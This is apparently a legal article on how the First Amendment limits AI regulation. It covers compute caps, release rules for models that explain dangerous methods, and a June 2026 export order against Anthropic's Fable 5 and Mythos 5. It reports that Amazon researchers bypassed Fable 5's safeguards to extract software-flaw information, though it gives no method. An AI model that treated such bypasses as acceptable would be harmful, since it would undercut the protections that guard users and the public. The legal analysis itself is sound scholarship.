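Of all possible rules on who may train or hold a model, *TikTok* most strongly supports one that restricts companies under a foreign adversary's control. Suppose Congress barred these companies from carrying out training runs above 10^26 operations in the United States, or from holding the weights of an American frontier model. To do either, a company would need a new owner, as TikTok did, and changing its model's behavior would not be enough. The reason for the rule would also be similar, because a foreign intelligence service could make the company hand over the weights and then use the model for its own attacks.

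A ban on training a new model would be easier to defend than a ban on holding one that people already use. The training ban takes no existing service away from anyone, and several steps lie between it and anything a user might have read. If a law takes offline a chatbot that millions of people talk to every day, the burden on them looks much like the burden on TikTok's users, and a court would find it harder to doubt that the First Amendment applies.

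The case is much less useful for a licensing rule that covers American companies. The foreign adversary mattered at almost every stage of the reasoning, and the justices stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. A state would also have trouble claiming the deference that Congress received on national security. If Congress barred Chinese-owned models because they repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, it would rely on much the same concern about content that Gorsuch refused to accept and the other justices took care not to rely on.

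The *TikTok* opinion could also help developers. *Arcara* describes the ink-tax category both as laws that inevitably single out speakers and as laws that burden them disproportionately, and the justices in *TikTok* quoted only the second, looser description. If ten of the eleven companies above a general compute limit train language models, the burden is arguably disproportionate even though the limit also applies to the eleventh, a weather forecaster. The developers would then get intermediate scrutiny, whereas under the stricter description they might get no First Amendment review at all.

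### Age checks on pornographic websites

A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The site can use government identification or transaction records. A site that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors see the material as a result. At least 21 other states have similar laws.

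In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a trade association for the pornography industry, several companies and a performer challenged a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review and allowed it. Six Supreme Court justices rejected both approaches and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

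The Court had long held that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, but may not ban that material for adults. Justice Thomas reasoned from there as follows:

1. A state's power to keep the material from minors includes the ordinary means of enforcing that limit.
2. Checking age is one of those means, as it is for alcohol, tobacco and handgun licences.
3. Nobody, adult or child, therefore has a right to see the material without proving their age.
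4. The burden on adults is only a by-product of regulating something the First Amendment does not protect.

Thomas compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards in United States v. O'Brien. O'Brien had no right to destroy his card, so the ban's effect on his protest was incidental. Adults likewise have no right to avoid the age check. Thomas added that strict scrutiny would endanger the age checks that shops have carried out for decades, because laws almost never survive that test. But he rejected the Fifth Circuit's more lenient test because adults do have a right to the material, and the check makes that right harder to exercise.

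Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. She argued that earlier rulings required strict scrutiny even for burdens lighter than a ban, and that Texas's law was similar to a 1996 federal law on indecent material online that the Court had struck down under that test. Thomas replied that the federal law was in effect a ban, because websites then had no reliable way to exclude children without also excluding adults. Reason's *Clarence Thomas Undermines Free Speech in Porn Site Age-Verification Case* (2025) objects that Thomas admitted Texas's law burdens adults' speech and still chose a weaker test because the state passed it in the name of protecting children.

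The objection has merit because the Texas law refers to content. A website could avoid the age checks by cutting its explicit material to a third of the site, while TikTok could not have avoided the law it faced by changing its content. Thomas's answer depends entirely on the state's power over what minors see.

Without that power, a legislature could use the same reasoning to make almost any restriction look incidental. It could declare that nobody has a right to publish a model without first letting officials test it, and then describe the delay as a by-product of testing. In *Paxton*, the claim that adults have no right to avoid the age check follows from what the Court had already decided about minors, whereas for AI the government would be assuming what it needed to prove.

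Suppose a state makes AI companies confirm that a user is a qualified biologist before their models answer advanced questions about viruses. This resembles Texas's age check, but Texas was screening out minors, who had no right to the material. An adult without a biology degree is free to read a virology textbook. The state can punish that adult for making a pathogen, but that power does not let it ban reading about how to make one. The check therefore burdens protected speech directly, and the state would need to justify it as a direct burden.

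The reasoning works better for a hacking agent, because nobody has a First Amendment right to break into a server. A state law requiring developers to check who was using such an agent would inconvenience a hospital's security team much as age checks inconvenience adults. The reasoning could also work for a service that imitates people's voices. If a state required the service to confirm that a customer had permission to copy a voice, it could argue that it was preventing fraud, which Thomas lists as unprotected speech. The burden on a comedian doing an impression would then be incidental.

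### Talk therapy in Colorado

More than two dozen states have full or partial bans on therapy meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*. Colorado's 2019 ban covered any "practice or treatment" that a licensed counsellor used on a minor for that purpose. A counsellor who broke it could be fined, put on probation or stripped of her licence. Kaley Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to her own counselling sessions, which consist only of talking. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical methods such as electric shocks.

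Colorado replied that its law mostly regulated conduct and reached speech only when the treatment consisted of words. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court rejected that defence 8–1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that it makes no difference what a law mostly regulates, as the Court had already held in *Cohen* and *Holder*. He added that if a state could reclassify talk therapy as conduct, it could also reclassify teaching or protesting, because they are activities too.

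He also restated when a restriction on speech counts as incidental to a rule on conduct. A court should ask whether:

- the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband; or
- the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, like a ban on outdoor fires that happens to stop someone burning a flag.

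Colorado's law met neither condition. Chiles's clients wanted to change their own feelings or behaviour, which is lawful. The state objected to what Chiles said to them, though it conceded that an unlicensed life coach could have given them the same advice.

Gorsuch found that the law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let a counsellor offer to help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not offer to help him change it. Viewpoint discrimination is worse than ordinary regulation by subject because the state allows one opinion and forbids the other. He held that rational-basis review and intermediate scrutiny were both too lenient, and the Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

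The majority left many kinds of regulation intact. States can still ban physical treatments. They can require businesses to disclose undisputed facts, within the limits set in *NIFLA*, and require surgeons to explain the risks of an operation, because operating without consent would be an assault. Patients can sue for malpractice, even over advice, but they must prove that the professional breached a duty and that the breach injured them. Gorsuch thought these requirements leave room for speech that a flat ban would prohibit.

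### Kagan and Jackson on neutral laws

Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Sotomayor, to say that the case would have been harder if the law had regulated what counsellors say on a subject without favouring either opinion about it. Such a law would still be content-based, but Kagan repeated her point from *Reed* that the Court sometimes relaxes strict scrutiny when censorship is not a realistic danger, as it did for a trademark rule in 2024. She thought relaxing it might also be right for many rules on medical speech, but left the question for another case.

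Jackson, the only dissenter, agreed that Colorado had restricted speech but thought the Court should have asked why. In her view, Colorado was setting a standard of care for a treatment that happened to use words instead of a scalpel. She noted that medical standards routinely favor one view over another. For example, a state may forbid a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody expects it to forbid the opposite advice as well. So she doubted that the neutral laws Kagan had in mind exist in medicine.

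Jackson is right that words can harm a patient as much as a device can. But her test depends heavily on how the government describes its main purpose, and almost every censor claims to be preventing harm. She tried to reduce that danger by confining her argument to health professionals treating patients, whose duties the law has long defined. That restriction makes the dissent less useful for AI, because a developer who releases a model to the public has no such relationship with its users.

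### The release rule and a text-only model

In *TikTok*, the justices asked whether the company could avoid the law by changing its speech. It could not, and they treated that as a sign that the law was neutral. The same question is a good way to compare the three laws with the AI rules.

| Law | Main way to comply | Would changing the words be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's sale requirement | End Chinese control | No |
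| Texas's age checks | Check visitors' ages | Yes, by cutting the explicit material |
| Colorado's ban, applied to talk | Stop offering the therapy | Yes, and nothing else would be |
| Training cap | Get a licence or train a smaller model | No |
| Release rule, applied to a hacking agent | Stop the model from breaking into servers | No |
| Release rule, applied to a text-only model | Stop the model from explaining dangerous methods | Yes, and nothing else would be |

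The last row is the hard case. Suppose a text-only model exceeds the limit in the volunteer study described earlier, and an official applying the release rule forbids the developer to publish the model.

A court should first check that the model is text-only. A developer may offer a model as a chatbot, but anyone who downloads its weights can connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes. If evaluators do this and the model breaks into a server, the official can rely on the break-in. *Chiles* requires courts to look at what a law in fact regulates, whatever the state calls it, so they need not accept a developer's label for its product either.

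If the danger comes only from what people learn by reading, the release rule is in the same position as Colorado's law. The rule may have many valid applications to hacking agents, but those would not help the government here, because the developer can limit its challenge to the rule's application to this model. Calling the model a product, or its release a deployment, would not help the government either.

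The government could answer that Chiles was a person speaking, whereas nobody speaks when a model produces text. *Chiles* does not settle that question. If a court agreed with the government, the developer could not claim the output as its own speech. But users would still claim a right to receive the information, and the official has banned the model precisely because they would understand that information. The government would take a considerable risk by relying on this defence alone.

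It might do better to argue that the instructions are integrally related to a crime. Making a biological weapon is unlawful, unlike anything Chiles's clients wanted to do. But the contraband example involves speech that is itself part of an unlawful sale. Most people who ask a public model about viruses are students, researchers or just curious, and the developer doesn't know which of them, if any, is planning an attack. The connection would be much closer if a user announced such a plan and the company knowingly let the model keep helping him. A law against knowingly giving that help has a good chance of counting as a regulation of conduct, but a ban on releasing the model to everyone probably does not.

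A liability law would also be easier to defend than a ban. A law that let victims sue a developer, but required them to prove that it was careless and that this caused their injuries, would resemble the malpractice claims that Gorsuch distinguished from Colorado's ban. This may be enough for ordinary injuries. But after an epidemic, the developer couldn't pay the victims even if they won, which is why legislators want to act before a model is released.

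The release rule has one clear advantage over Colorado's law, because it doesn't take sides in a debate. On Kagan's approach, a court might therefore apply something milder than strict scrutiny. However, only Sotomayor joined her, and her opinion concerned doctors and counsellors, so the government cannot count on a majority. If drafters exempted models that defend the government's record on vaccines, for instance, the rule would favour a viewpoint and the government would lose this argument.

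The government should therefore expect strict scrutiny. In *Paxton*, Thomas wrote that the Court had upheld a law under that test only once in a free-speech case, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. *Holder* did not name its standard, but both Thomas and Gorsuch now describe it as strict scrutiny. Thomas called the case unusual because of the Court's deference on national security. A federal ban on a model that could help cause an epidemic might receive similar deference if security agencies supported it with evidence. A state that enforced the same ban based on its own volunteer study would have a much harder time defending it.

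## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The federal government had no law like the release rule, so it relied on export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court decided whether it had restricted speech.

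### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to help them defend computer systems.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. The shutdown seems to have taken longer, because Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to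 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the loss of access at 9:59 p.m.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to point out flaws in software. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

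On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but his letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Some reports date Fable 5's return too early. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026), for example, puts it around 18 June. The timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes no such return, and on 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the model's "continued unavailability". Mythos 5 was the only model that partially returned.

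Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

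### Whether using a model online is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that chip companies have received "is informed" letters fairly often, usually about particular customers in China.

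Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority cited in the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the regulation contains no reason for requiring a Canadian programmer to have a licence.

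Export law can apply inside the United States too. If a company in California hands controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it occurs only when there is a "release" of technology or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that people who use a model online receive technology or source code, because they send a request and get an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export law. Congress is still considering the Remote Access Security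 Act, which would be much less necessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. A user who distils a model acquires some of its abilities, which looks more like an export than ordinary use does. But the order also covered a person who asked one question, and the exclusion of object code suggests that merely being able to reconstruct technology is not enough to count as an export.

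Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer from a model might count as technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

Rozenshtein's theory would also make the First Amendment problem worse. If an answer is an export because of the information in it, the order looks much more like the ban in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* than like the draft-card law. To defend the order as a rule on conduct, government lawyers would prefer to argue that foreigners were using a powerful machine. But BIS has long treated the use of a machine over the internet as a service that export law does not cover. The government would therefore struggle to win on both the statute and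 the Constitution with the same description of what Anthropic was exporting.

The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but gave nobody a copy. The exemption is much more useful to a developer who posts weights for anyone to download. If it covers those weights, the result is poor for a government worried about dangerous models, because export law can more easily restrict an online service, which the developer can switch off, than an open release, which nobody can reverse.

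### Legion's suit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion, sued over it in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a judge to vacate the order.

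MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes claims that the order exceeded the 2018 export act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. The summary lists no First Amendment claim. Legion also argued that no existing export category covers cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

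One of Legion's arguments did draw on a rule meant to protect free speech. IEEPA, the main law on economic sanctions, forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review notes that Legion invoked this exception. But the letter relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exception.

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) was also difficult because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the APA's rules on court review. A First Amendment claim would have avoided this exemption, as Philip Karn's did in the dispute over his diskette.

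The order was no longer in effect a week after Legion sued, so the suit had probably become moot. Courts sometimes continue such a case when the government could easily repeat what it did. Legion had some evidence of that, since Lutnick had reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to adjust the controls if circumstances changed. Business Standard reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. But the suit produced no ruling on the First Amendment, and the order's constitutionality remains undecided.

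### Conduct or speech

The government has a respectable argument that the order regulated conduct. The order did not single out any message, and it applied to foreign users regardless of what they wanted from the models. The stated fear was that foreign intelligence services would use the models. The order also depended on who the user was, just as the requirement to sell TikTok depended on who owned the app. Most of the people the order named were abroad, where foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights.

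But the order also affected people who do have those rights. The Supreme Court said in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. Americans lost Fable 5 too. A court would probably look at that practical effect, as the justices did in *TikTok*, even if the government argued that Anthropic chose to cut them off. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom presumably used it to write. They could switch to Anthropic's older models, which reduces the burden on their speech but doesn't remove it.

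The reported safeguard failure also fits the conduct argument less well than the order's wording does. Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to tell them about software flaws, which is closer to the security report discussed earlier than to a model breaking into a server by itself. Anthropic regained its model after training a classifier to block such answers. Unlike TikTok, Anthropic could apparently escape the restriction partly by changing what its model would write, though it also made other promises and the letter itself didn't offer that option.

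A judge would probably treat the order as content-neutral and, if it burdened speech at all, apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need the kind of evidence the cable cases require, including evidence that cutting off Fable 5 reduced the danger.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, distinguishes between controlling only models that add to what an adversary could already do and controlling any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, blocking one model while leaving the others online did little to stop an attacker. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can recall an ability after it has spread. But intermediate scrutiny favours the first,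 since a restriction that leaves the danger unchanged does not advance the government's interest.

The government could answer that Fable 5 was different because it ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a wider failure of its safeguards would have released much greater abilities. Anthropic concedes that probably nobody can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. The fear is reasonable, and judges defer to the executive on national security, but the public evidence for it is thin. Most of what is known about the tests comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting them favourably, and the government never published its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July only that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks.

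The order's breadth would be another difficulty. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The government could have limited the order to users in the countries whose intelligence services it feared. Anthropic might not have been able to identify all of those users either, since people can disguise their location, but that narrower order would have burdened far fewer people.

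Anthropic was also the only company to receive such an order. That can support a claim under *Arcara* if the order singled out a speaker, and it can suggest that the stated reason was a pretext. Just Security mentions speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. According to The Next Web, that designation followed the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. If officials had cut off Fable 5 to punish Anthropic for its opinions, calling the order an export control would not make it lawful.

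Nobody has shown that this happened. OpenAI also faced pressure that June, but through a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. It released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports.

### Prior restraint and the censor's duties

A government with good reasons for acting can still lose in court because of how it acts. Courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint than of a later penalty. A penalty normally follows a trial, while a restraint can keep lawful material from the public before a judge has reviewed it.

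*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) divides prior restraints into two kinds. The classic kind forbids a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, and the paper treats his phrase as the test. In 1979 a trial judge blocked a magazine article said to explain the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

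An administrative restraint is a licensing scheme, under which people may speak once an official approves. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, and convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board refused had to go to court himself, with no assurance of a quick decision. It held that a censor must:

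- approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period;
- prove in court that the First Amendment does not protect the film; and
- leave the final decision to a judge, who must make it promptly.

The requirement for clear standards comes mainly from other cases. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), for example, the Court objected to an ordinance that let officials refuse a parade permit for reasons as vague as public "convenience".

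The June order would do badly if these safeguards applied to it.

| Safeguard | The June order | A possible licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The department published no test for a model to pass | A fixed test with a published limit |
| Quick decision | The department announced no deadline for restoring access | Automatic approval after 30 days unless the agency goes to court |
| Court review | A customer had to start the case | The agency has to start the case, and a judge decides quickly |
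| Burden of proof | Anthropic needed a licence | The agency has to prove the danger |

Anthropic says that it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In their own letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked what standard the department had used, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had followed the notice and interagency process in the 2018 act. Kessler later said that no interagency review was required.

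These faults don't prove that the order was unconstitutional, because the safeguards apply only if it licensed speech, and even some speech licensing doesn't need all of them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system doesn't need the full *Freedman* procedure. Such a system still needs standards clear enough for a court to review, and it is doubtful that the June order met even that requirement. The order gave the government the same almost unlimited discretion that troubled the panel in *Bernstein*.

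### Building the safeguards into a licence

Mark and Scher propose "approval regulation", in which a developer would need permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer it online. They compare this to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The government would have to apply clear standards, decide promptly and justify any refusal, and courts could review its decisions. For tests of dangerous knowledge, which they expect courts to treat as content-based, they would specify exactly which information counts as high-risk, starting from the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

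Under the proposal, companies would have to show that a model is safe before they got approval, as drug companies do, but *Freedman* requires the government to prove its case. The two can be reconciled if the developer only has to supply the test results and the agency has to persuade a judge that they justify a refusal. That would make the licence weaker than a drug licence, because a model whose risks nobody understood would be allowed. Anthropic's draft federal bill, described earlier, would have the same consequence, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a dangerous model.

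Timing could also be a problem. Mark and Scher worry that agency procedure is too slow for AI, and a judge with 30 days may not understand a complicated test. But *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while the court decides, so a law could block a release for a few weeks and still leave the final decision to the court.

Even if it provides a prompt and fair hearing, a government must still meet the test for restricting the speech in question. A licence for text-only models that explain how to make pathogens would probably still face strict scrutiny. *Thomas* suggests that clear standards and ordinary court review might be enough for the training cap, which depends on a count of operations.

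Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that licensing for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because if a court later decides that weights are speech, it could strike down an entire licensing law that lacks those protections, even as applied to plainly dangerous models. If the protections prove unnecessary, the government will have lost only a little time explaining its refusals to judges.

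### After the order

The government's main framework after June was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a system for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. A developer could use that remark in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island system in which a commission could not ban books but sent distributors notices, backed by the threat of prosecution, about the ones it disliked. A request to delay a model can likewise be a prior restraint if the company has good reason to fear what happens when it refuses.

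Formal controls on weights are more recent. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences for exporting some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. After the June order, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use a temporary export category to publish technical criteria for models, so that every developer would at least know which models were covered. In October 2026, Vagle was still describing this as a critical period for deciding how to regulate weights. The interim rule that BIS issued that November concerns advanced chips and access to the data centres that hold them.

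## Scholars' objections to the speech–conduct line, 1975–2026

The government could describe the June order as a limit on foreigners' use of a powerful machine, and Anthropic could call it a limit on what people may learn. Legal scholars have argued for half a century that choosing between such labels is a poor way to decide a case, but they disagree about what a court should ask instead.

Five of their proposals lead to different results when applied to one example. In the example, an official applies the release rule to a text-only model because untrained volunteers in the study described earlier used it to learn laboratory procedures that resemble steps in making a pathogen.

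### How the harm comes about

Between 1969 and 1974 the Supreme Court reversed three convictions for mistreating the American flag, the last of them in *Spence*. Each time it avoided deciding whether the First Amendment protects flag desecration in general. John Hart Ely, a law professor, thought the justices hesitated because burning a flag looks so much like burning a draft card.

Ely's *Flag Desecration* (1975) argues that a protest cannot be divided into speech and conduct, because the same act is wholly both. Wattad's *John Hart Ely* (2012) describes it as 100 percent expression and 100 percent conduct. A court should therefore ask whether the harm the state objects to would occur even if the act meant nothing to anyone, or occurs because people understand the message. Burning a draft card, for example, makes it useless to the draft board whether or not anyone understands the protest.

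Ely's test first asks whether the harm depends on the message. If it doesn't, the court weighs the state's interest against the burden on expression. If it does, Ely thought that weighing case by case was too dangerous, and that the court should ask only whether the message belongs to a category already defined as unprotected, such as incitement. Wattad explains that using categories still involves balancing, but too abstractly for the facts of one case to sway the result. The Supreme Court asked much the same question about harm in *Texas v. Johnson*, and one of Justice Gorsuch's two conditions in *Chiles* resembles it.

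The model's instructions can do harm only if a reader understands them, so the example falls in the stricter group under Ely's question. No established category of unprotected speech clearly covers accurate scientific instruction offered to the general public, so the ban would have to pass strict scrutiny.

The government's best reply is that it wants to prevent epidemics and has no objection to anyone's ideas, but almost any censor can describe an innocent final aim. *Speech as Conduct* (Volokh 2004; final version 2005) shows this with prosecutions from the First World War. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to wilfully obstruct military recruitment, by speech or other means. Prosecutors could have used it against someone who burned down a recruiting office. They also used it against Eugene Debs, the socialist leader, for an antiwar speech, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction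 in 1919. The government wanted to raise an army, as it did in O'Brien's time, but Debs's speech could obstruct recruitment only by persuading people. Lawyers now generally regard the Court's decision as wrong.

Volokh calls a law "content-based as applied" when it covers a person's words because of what they communicate, even if the law's text never mentions speech. A law against helping criminals is applied this way when it covers a crime manual because of what the manual explains, while a ban on noise above 90 decibels applies to a bullhorn whatever the speaker shouts. Volokh would presume a content-based application unconstitutional unless the speech falls within a recognised exception or the restriction passes strict scrutiny. The First Amendment encyclopedia at MTSU similarly describes breach-of-the-peace laws as "direct in effect" when they punish speech for the reaction it provokes.

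On Volokh's account, a general ban on distributing anything that increases the risk of an epidemic would raise no First Amendment question when applied to a vial of virus, but applying it to the text-only model would raise the same question as the release rule.

### Crime manuals and exceptions

The difficulty for Volokh is that the law has always punished much harmful talk without strict scrutiny, including perjury, criminal conspiracy and agreements to fix prices. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The court held that speech with the same effect as punishable conduct may be punishable under the same general laws. A government defending the release rule would cite *Rice*, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended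 to help criminals, and few developers intend that.

Volokh agrees that the law should be able to punish conspiracy and most verbal help with crimes, but he objects to courts relabelling this speech as conduct. He wants them to explain why it is unprotected and where the boundaries lie, as they do for libel and incitement.

The label "conduct" often comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment rarely protects words used as an integral part of a crime. According to Volokh, people have since used *Giboney* to justify restrictions on doctors recommending marijuana, calls for political boycotts and swearing in public. The case gives no way to tell which of these restrictions are valid.

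On this view, the government would have to argue openly for a new exception in the pathogen example. A court would have to decide how detailed the instructions must be, how deadly the weapon must be, and whether it matters that the developer meant no harm. Those are the right questions, and a judge can avoid all of them by calling the release "deployment". But the government might well lose the argument. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to create an exception for videos of animal cruelty and said it would not add new exceptions simply by weighing the value of speech against its harm. Without an exception, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, as it would under Ely's approach.

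### What officials had in mind

In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*, the city had used an ordinance against symbols that arouse racial anger to charge a teenager who burned a cross on a Black family's property. If the prosecutor had charged him with trespass instead, he would have had no First Amendment defence, although he would have done and said the same thing. Kagan, then a law professor in Chicago, asks in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996) why the choice of charge should matter so much.

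Kagan concludes that courts treat laws aimed at speech more strictly than general laws that also restrict it as an indirect way to search for bad motives. Officials who want to suppress an idea won't admit it, so courts look for signs. Legislators who voted for a general vandalism law probably had no message in mind, since such a law is an imprecise way to censor. Legislators writing a law about speech think about messages whether they mean to or not. The loss to speakers cannot explain the stricter treatment, because a city that forbids people to paint swastikas on synagogues stops no more speech than one that forbids all vandalism. Distortion of public debate doesn't explain it either, since a general law can also fall on one side of a debate, as the draft-card law did by affecting almost nobody but opponents of the war.

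In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court gave more deference to laws aimed at dangerous speech, reasoning that the legislature had at least considered the danger. On Kagan's reading, the Court later saw that deliberate judgment as the threat.

The theory also accounts for the exceptions in *Arcara*. A general law that in practice applies only to speakers gives no more assurance of innocent motives than a law that names speakers. And if an expressive act triggers the penalty, a prosecutor or jury may be punishing the message. Kagan adds that every case in which the Court had used intermediate scrutiny for an incidental burden, including O'Brien's, showed signs of hostility.

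Applied to the pathogen example, Kagan's article starts from strict scrutiny, as Ely and Volokh do. She expected strict scrutiny where a general law applies because of what words communicate, since officials' own opinions can so easily affect how they enforce it. That reason is weak here because a laboratory protocol expresses no political view, and a fixed test with a published limit leaves officials little room to favour anyone. A court that cared mainly about motive could therefore apply a less strict standard, as Kagan has since suggested for some content-based laws in her opinions in *Reed* and *Chiles*. The New York Times observed in January 2015, before the decision in *Reed*, that she had been struggling with the implications of her theory since she joined the Court.

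Kagan's approach is much less favourable to the June order, which singled out a company already in a dispute with the administration. She argues that bad motives can rarely be proved, so courts should notice the signs of them.

Volokh objects to Kagan's focus on motive because a law covering a wide range of conduct gives little reason to suspect legislators of a bad motive, yet courts should still protect an antiwar speaker from it. Kagan has an answer for a speaker like Debs, because she also worries about the motives of prosecutors and juries. Her answer is weaker when scrupulous officials ban an AI model after a pathogen test, since a virology student who would have learned from the model loses just as much whatever the officials' motives. Volokh seems right about this, and Kagan called her theory primarily descriptive and did not claim that a sensible system would care only about motive.

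### Recognised media

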